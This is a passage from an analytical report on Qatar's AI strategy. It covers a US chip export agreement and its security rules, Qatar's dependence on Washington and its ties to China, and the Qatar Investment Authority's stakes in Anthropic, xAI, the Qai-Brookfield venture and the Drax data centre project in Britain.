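At the 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip that analysts use for the Gulf, 300,000 chips would need 600 to 900 megawatts. Running all year, they would consume between a tenth and a seventh as much electricity as Qatar generated in 2023. Qai's share alone would need 200 to 300 megawatts. MEEZA's contract, one of the few Qatari projects with a published size, is for 3.6 megawatts. Qai was already installing AI hardware with MEEZA in October, but most of the data halls and power connections still have to be built before the end of 2028 if Qatar is to use the whole allowance.

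The agreement's security rules cover three ways a Chinese company could gain access to the chips. Rules on physical access are meant to stop the chips from being smuggled out of the building, and rules on remote access cover renting them over the internet. "Know your customer" checks, which require the operator to establish who a client really is, are supposed to catch a Chinese company renting through a front company. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, is to monitor compliance.

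The release leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge these rules. It does not name the chip models or the American companies, or give a yearly schedule. It also does not explain how deeply an operator must investigate its customers, what inspectors may see, or what happens after a violation. It puts the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". Even $20 billion would be about $67,000 a chip, well above the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's chief executive quoted for a Blackwell chip in 2024. The estimate probably includes servers and networking, or later and more expensive chips.

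It is also unclear which document contains the ceiling. Al Sayed's counterpart was Jacob Helberg of the State Department, pictured with him in Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). Arab News lists the partnership's aims as access to advanced technology, investment in both directions and closer ties between companies. Gulf Times mentions an "artificial intelligence acceleration partnership" but gives no number of chips. The ceiling may therefore come from a separate undertaking by the Commerce Department rather than the text the two governments signed in public. This would matter if the governments disagreed about the ceiling, because a department can usually revise its own licensing policy more easily than it can change a joint agreement.

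The dialogue's joint statement adds little about chips. According to the Qatar News Agency's paraphrase, published by Gulf Times, the United States welcomed Qatar's membership of Pax Silica and growing cooperation in "superintelligence, high-performance computing, trusted digital infrastructure, cybersecurity". Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability, but here the Trump administration seems to use it for the AI industry in general, since the Commerce Department also calls Qai a "Super Intelligence company".

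In March 2024, under President Biden, the two governments "recognized the urgent need for common-sense guardrails" for AI after their sixth dialogue, according to the Qatari Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the U.S.-Qatar Strategic Dialogue*. The paraphrase of the 2026 statement contains nothing similar. Qatar agreed to both statements, which suggests that the American side decides their tone and that Qatar does not consider AI safety worth a dispute with Washington.

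### Whether the chips would be safe in Qatar

The Commerce Department defends the deal on grounds of security, trade and American leadership in AI. American companies would gain substantially if Qatar and the American operators bought $20 billion of chips over two years. Those sales would average $10 billion a year, more than two and a half times the value of all American exports to Qatar in 2024, which was $3.8 billion.

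The security argument for selling chips to the Gulf under American rules is that Gulf states would otherwise turn to China. This argument was weak in 2025, when Huawei had few chips to sell abroad. It is stronger over the long run, because a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia's hardware and software will find it expensive to switch later.

Critics of the Gulf deals doubt that anyone can enforce the rules. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, complained in May 2025 that nobody had explained how the Saudis and Emiratis would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in June 2025, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. They also found that the Bureau of Industry and Security had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia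 and Australia. The bureau will also monitor Qatar's chips, though none of the three was writing about Qatar.

Other critics object to Qatar's relations with Hamas and Iran. Jonathan Schanzer of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, has long attacked American governments for rewarding a state that hosts Hamas. On the day of the signing, Qatar was still trying to bridge differences between Tehran and Washington, as IANS reported in *US, Qatar sign minerals pact, back free passage through Hormuz* (2026). This objection is less convincing as an argument about chips, because Washington itself uses these contacts and hosting Hamas's political office does not give Hamas access to a data centre. The contacts matter more in Congress, where they could lose the agreement votes.

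The worry about China deserves more attention, and it applies more to Qai than to the American operators. Those operators would run two thirds of the capacity and answer directly to American courts and regulators, which makes smuggling less likely but does not determine who may rent the chips. Qai is a new state company that will need customers for 100,000 chips, and Qatar has had so little advanced hardware until now that it has no real record, good or bad, of guarding it. A published standard for checking Qai's customers would answer the critics better than further assurances that the requirements are "rigorous".

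### Dependence on Washington

The bigger risk for Qatar may be that the rules work but Washington later changes its mind. In June 2026, for example, the Department of Commerce forced Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to cut off its two newest models for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Access returned on 1 July. Asked about the episode during the Pax Silica summit, a State Department representative said that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive", and that the coalition was built on that understanding. Members could reasonably conclude that joining did not protect them from such cutoffs.

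Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued the following week that the embargo had badly damaged American hopes of exporting AI. Chips are a somewhat safer purchase than access to a model, because the US government can cut off an online service more easily than it can disable hardware in Doha. But operators of large data centres typically replace chips within four to six years, so the first to arrive under the agreement would be due for replacement in the early 2030s, after Commerce's commitment has expired.

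Qatar's position is also weaker than that of the Emirates, whose approved companies have not needed licences since July. Qatar has an export ceiling, an end date and a promise that the US Commerce Department will authorize exports below the ceiling. The 200,000 chips in American data centres in Qatar would give the country rent, jobs and fast local service, but the operators would decide whom to serve and could move new investment elsewhere.

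Defenders of the deal can fairly reply that Qatar has relied on the United States for its defence for decades, and that chips add little to this dependence. The United States also relies on Qatar, for the Al Udeid air base and as a mediator. Losing access to chips would wreck Qatar's AI plans but would not threaten its income from gas. These are good reasons for Qatar to accept the bargain, but they do not make Qatar less dependent, and they weaken as hospitals, ministries and companies come to rely on services that run on those chips.

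### Inclusive governance and the ties to China

Qatar's membership of Pax Silica, whose members Washington selects, seems at first to conflict with its calls at the United Nations for AI rules that include everyone. Bean lists among the usual complaints about Pax Silica that it centres on the United States and leaves out important countries, including Canada and Mexico.

Belonging to Pax Silica does not by itself conflict much with taking part in the Global Dialogue, though, because Pax Silica deals with supply chains and the Dialogue deals with principles and shared evidence. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June, and the EU also spoke in support of the UN's scientific panel in Geneva. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in the same month, days before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue.

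The conflict is sharper over regulation. Qatar signed the June statement in Washington, which favours growth over strict rules, less than two weeks before its communications minister asked in Geneva for safe AI and human oversight. The two positions are compatible if oversight stays voluntary or light, but Qatar would have to disown one of them if the Dialogue ever moved towards strict obligations for AI companies. Qatar has not had to choose between them because both texts are non-binding.

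Qatar's diplomacy and its purchases also diverge on who gets compute. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN panel found that the United States and China hold about 75 and 15 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Every chip that reaches Doha would make that distribution slightly more even. Control would change less, because American companies would run two thirds of the new capacity. The agreement as announced also reserves nothing for poorer countries. Qatar could narrow the gap between its diplomacy and its purchases by offering some of Qai's computing time to universities in countries that cannot buy chips, if the American customer rules allow it.

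Qatar's ties to China are mostly in gas. Sinopec and China National Petroleum Corporation, both state companies, signed contracts in 2022 and 2023 to buy Qatari liquefied gas for 27 years, and nothing in the Pax Silica commitments prevents these purchases. Qatar's telecommunications ties are harder to reconcile with the commitments, because both Qatari mobile operators have worked with Huawei on their 5G networks and the declaration's "trusted technology ecosystems" explicitly include communications systems and fibre-optic cables. Washington could ask Qatar to replace Chinese equipment near the new data centres, or make that a condition of later approvals.

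China is also building its own institution. Tanner and colleagues report that twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. It appeals to the same countries that Qatar does at the United Nations, and to the same grievance about unequal access. Qatar's dealings with the organization are a better test of its independence than its UN speeches, because closer ties to it could hurt Qatar's standing in Washington.

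## AI investment as an instrument of Qatari diplomacy

QatarEnergy, the state gas company, pays taxes, royalties and dividends to the government, which covers its spending first and passes surpluses to its investment fund, QIA. QIA buys minority stakes in foreign AI companies and funds AI data centres through Qai.

In return, Qatar may get profits, access to technology, a presence in partner countries and goodwill. The profits are the best documented, although most are unrealised. The evidence for a presence abroad is a planned project at Drax in Britain. Access and goodwill are mostly inferred. Anthropic and xAI, the two leading AI developers in QIA's portfolio, did not promise Qatar any special use of their models in their funding announcements. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, QIA's shareholding did not exempt Qataris.

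### The stakes in Anthropic and xAI

QIA first invested in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in September 2025. Anthropic (2025) named it as one of more than a dozen "significant investors" in a $13 billion round, but Maceda reported that QIA did not disclose its share. QIA also joined a $30 billion round in February 2026 and a $65 billion round later that year, according to Zawya. Other investors led all three rounds. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion over this period. After dilution from the new shares, a stake bought in the first round would have more than quadrupled in value.

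A subsidiary of the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) committed $375 million to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, and his AI company, xAI, listed QIA among its investors in December 2024. Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) cited one unnamed person as saying that QIA was investing in another round, but Musk denied that xAI was raising money. xAI itself named QIA as an investor in the $20 billion round it completed in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026) reported that the company did not specify individual amounts or separate debt from equity. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI a month later in exchange for shares, so QIA presumably now owns part of the combined business.

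Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large these stakes are. One per cent of Anthropic would be worth almost $10 billion at the latest valuation, but QIA may own much less than that.

### Qai and the Brookfield venture

QIA announced Qai on 8 December 2025. Qai's chairman, Abdullah bin Hamad Al Misnad, runs the prime minister's executive office, according to Middle East AI News' *Brookfield, Qai form $20B AI infrastructure venture*. Since the prime minister also runs foreign policy, Qai is much closer to Qatar's diplomats than an ordinary company in QIA's portfolio is.

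A day later Qai and Brookfield, an asset manager with over $1 trillion under management, announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure "in Qatar and select international markets". Middle East AI News wrote that they had established the venture, but Brookfield (2025) described a partnership "to establish" one and did not say how much each side would contribute or how much they would borrow. Brookfield planned to invest through its new AI infrastructure fund, which had $5 billion in commitments against a target of $10 billion and was part of a wider programme aiming for up to $100 billion. Such totals usually include debt and other investors' money, so the $20 billion is probably also a target for total investment, of which QIA's cash would be only a part.

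The venture's first stated purpose was an "Integrated Compute center" in Qatar, but the partners gave no site, capacity or opening date for it. Qai's October 2026 deployment with MEEZA is much more modest. MEEZA houses and runs the hardware in one of its existing data centres, and Qai sells computing services to companies that want to keep their data under Qatari law. Qai's chief operating officer told Gulf Times that it was installing "the most advanced chipset compatible with the data centre infrastructure", which suggests the building limited the choice of chips. The companies called this an "initial deployment" and did not publish its value or the number of chips.

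| Commitment | Date | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge to invest in the United States | May 2025 | $500 billion over a decade | Statement of intent |
| Anthropic | September 2025, twice more in 2026 | QIA's share undisclosed | Invested |
| xAI | January 2026, after earlier rounds | QIA's share undisclosed | Invested |
| Brookfield venture | December 2025 | $20 billion | Agreement announced; no published split of capital |
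| MEEZA deployment | October 2026 | Undisclosed | Initial deployment under way |
| Drax, first phase | November 2026 | £2.5 billion | No tenant or final investment decision |

### The Drax project

Drax owns Britain's largest power station, in North Yorkshire, and wanted a data centre there before Qatar was involved. In December 2025 it was planning a 100-megawatt centre that could open by 2027, according to Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* (2025). On 3 November 2026 it announced a partnership with Brookfield and Radiant, Brookfield's AI infrastructure company. The first phase is still up to 100 megawatts but is now due to open in early 2028. A second phase would add up to 500 megawatts by 2031, and a third would take the site past 1 gigawatt.

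The Brookfield-Qai venture is to pay for the £2.5 billion first phase, according to *Drax plans a £20B AI data centre at Britain’s largest power station* (Stan, 2026). That is about $3.4 billion, or a sixth of the venture's announced size. Brookfield estimates that the whole campus could cost more than £20 billion, including chips. *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (MEED, 2026) describes the venture as providing capital for the full gigawatt. But £20 billion is nearly $27 billion, more than the venture's announced total across all countries, so the later phases would need other funding.

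Qatar would have little control over the site. *Brookfield plans £20bn AI data centre at Drax power station* (Sean, 2026) reports that Drax supplies the land and the grid connection, and that Radiant is to find the customers. Drax's *Enabling the UK's digital future* lists Drax, Brookfield and Radiant as the data centre's developers and operators, and does not mention Qai or Qatar. A hundred megawatts could run between 33,000 and 50,000 chips at the rates analysts use for the Gulf. Chips in Yorkshire would presumably not count towards Washington's ceiling for Qatar, but the tenant would use them, while Qai would receive a share of the income.

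The project's local publicity leaves out Qatar, which would be odd if the aim were goodwill among the British public. Its diplomatic side is more visible in the Qatari press. The Peninsula's *Qai builds strong global AI partnerships through major UK data centre project* (2026) presents Drax as part of Qai's international strategy, and the Qatari daily Al-Sharq reported on 18 November that several British ministers and officials had praised the "strategic partnership". Ten days earlier, Britain's growth minister had called data centres "essential infrastructure", according to *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction* (Chen, 2026), but that was a statement of general policy. British ministers want data centres from almost any friendly investor, so their approval of this one does not show that Qatar has gained any special standing.

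The British government also has more power over this investment than Qatar gains over the government by making it. The data centre's first phase would draw electricity from the national grid. Drax wants to supply the second phase directly from its own generators, but its subsidy contract for 2027 to 2031 requires it to ask permission. The government and the Low Carbon Contracts Company, which manages such contracts, would weigh the cost to consumers, energy security and sustainability. Sustainability may be the hardest test to meet, because the station burns wood pellets and analysts call it Britain's largest emitter of carbon dioxide. Drax needs new income because the government is cutting its support, currently £2 million a day, by about half. It will therefore lobby for permission whoever its investors are, so a favourable decision would be hard to attribute to Qatar.

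No part of the data centre has been built yet. The first phase still needs planning permission, regulatory and grid approvals, a tenant, commercial contracts and a final investment decision from each partner. Drax calls the project "early stage". The existing grid connection is an advantage in Britain, where developers can wait years for one, but opening the data centre in early 2028 leaves at most sixteen months to get the approvals and build it.

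### Commercial investor or buyer of influence

QIA presents itself as a commercial investor. According to Entarabi's *Qatar Investment Authority increases its investment in Anthropic*, it explained its latest Anthropic investment as part of a strategy of backing leading technology companies. Its results there support this account, as does the fact that Fidelity and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, which have no apparent reason to advance Qatari foreign policy, invested in the same businesses.

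Qatari officials also talk about partnership and diversification, and QIA uses the same language about Qai. In QIA's *Brookfield and Qai Form $20 Billion Strategic Investment Partnership for AI Infrastructure* (2025), chief executive Mohammed Al Sowaidi linked the venture to Qatar's national development plan and an "innovation-based economy". Different explanations fit different parts of the portfolio. The shares in Anthropic look like a financial investment, while Qai has a national purpose and a chairman from the prime minister's office.

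Critics think the money buys influence, but their best evidence of influence over governments comes from outside QIA's AI portfolio. In 2024 QIA and an Abu Dhabi firm put $1.5 billion into the investment company of Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, and in 2025 Qatar gave the United States a Boeing 747 worth about $400 million for Trump's use. If such favours helped Qatar get chips, they worked slowly, because the chips came a year after the Emirati and Saudi approvals. The State Department has also said publicly that it values Qatar as a partner partly for its investment. That looks more like an open bargain than hidden influence, although it could still be a bad bargain for the United States.

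In July 2025, WIRED published an internal message in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek money from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not happy about it. But the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought it would be very hard to stay at the frontier of AI without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted purely financial investments that gave the investors no control. He still opposed building the largest AI data centres in the Gulf, where authoritarian governments could seize or exploit them.

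Anthropic was open to the charge that it had changed its principles when it needed cash. When the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi money, citing national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source that the company "had previously ignored". This slightly overstates the change, because an Abu Dhabi state fund bought about $500 million of the FTX shares, though the money went to FTX's creditors and not to Anthropic. Amodei had expected to be accused of hypocrisy and considered the accusation mistaken because he had objected to putting data centres in the Gulf, not to taking its money.

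Amodei himself raised a better objection, that an investor without votes can still have soft power if the company hopes for its money in the next round. He answered that Anthropic should take what it could get without conditions and refuse if investors asked for more. QIA has since joined two further rounds, so the situation he worried about now exists. The risk is limited as long as QIA is one of many willing investors, and it would grow if other capital became scarce.

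The available evidence on formal control favours QIA's account. Neither Anthropic nor xAI announced a board seat or special voting rights for it. At Anthropic, a separate trust can choose a majority of the directors, which limits what any shareholder could do. Investment screening rules also support QIA's account, though less clearly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small stake in a sensitive technology company if the investor gets a board seat, confidential technical information or a say in important decisions. A state fund that wants to avoid a review therefore has good reason to ask for none of these. The committee keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it examined QIA.

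Changes in company policy would be stronger evidence. In January 2026, four months after QIA's first investment, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He had not softened on export controls in general, but Qatar had no reason to want him to soften on China. If Anthropic dropped its objections to large data centres in the Gulf, or placed one in Qatar, the critics would have a much stronger case.

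### The American pledge and the war with Iran

Al Sowaidi said in May 2025 that QIA planned to invest another $500 billion in the United States over the following decade. QIA's total assets were then about $524 billion by outside estimates. To invest $50 billion a year, QIA would have to receive a great deal of new gas income, sell investments elsewhere, or count reinvested American profits towards the total. The pledge may also overlap with the $1.2 trillion that the White House announced that month.

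The war has made new gas income less certain. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas export complex. Saad Al Kaabi, the energy minister, estimated that repairs would take three to five years, during which Qatar would lose 17 per cent of its export capacity and about $20 billion a year in revenue. Each year's loss would equal the announced size of the Brookfield venture. Transfers to QIA could fall by more than 17 per cent, because the fund receives only what is left after government spending.

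After the war began, Zawya put QIA's assets at more than $580 billion, but the fund publishes no full accounts, so estimates are too rough to show growth. QIA also invested in Anthropic's $65 billion round during the war. The conflict has probably reduced the money flowing into the fund without yet forcing it to give up the AI investments it wants most. The American pledge is more at risk because it depends on a decade of income. The later phases at Drax are also more at risk, since no partner has yet committed money to them.
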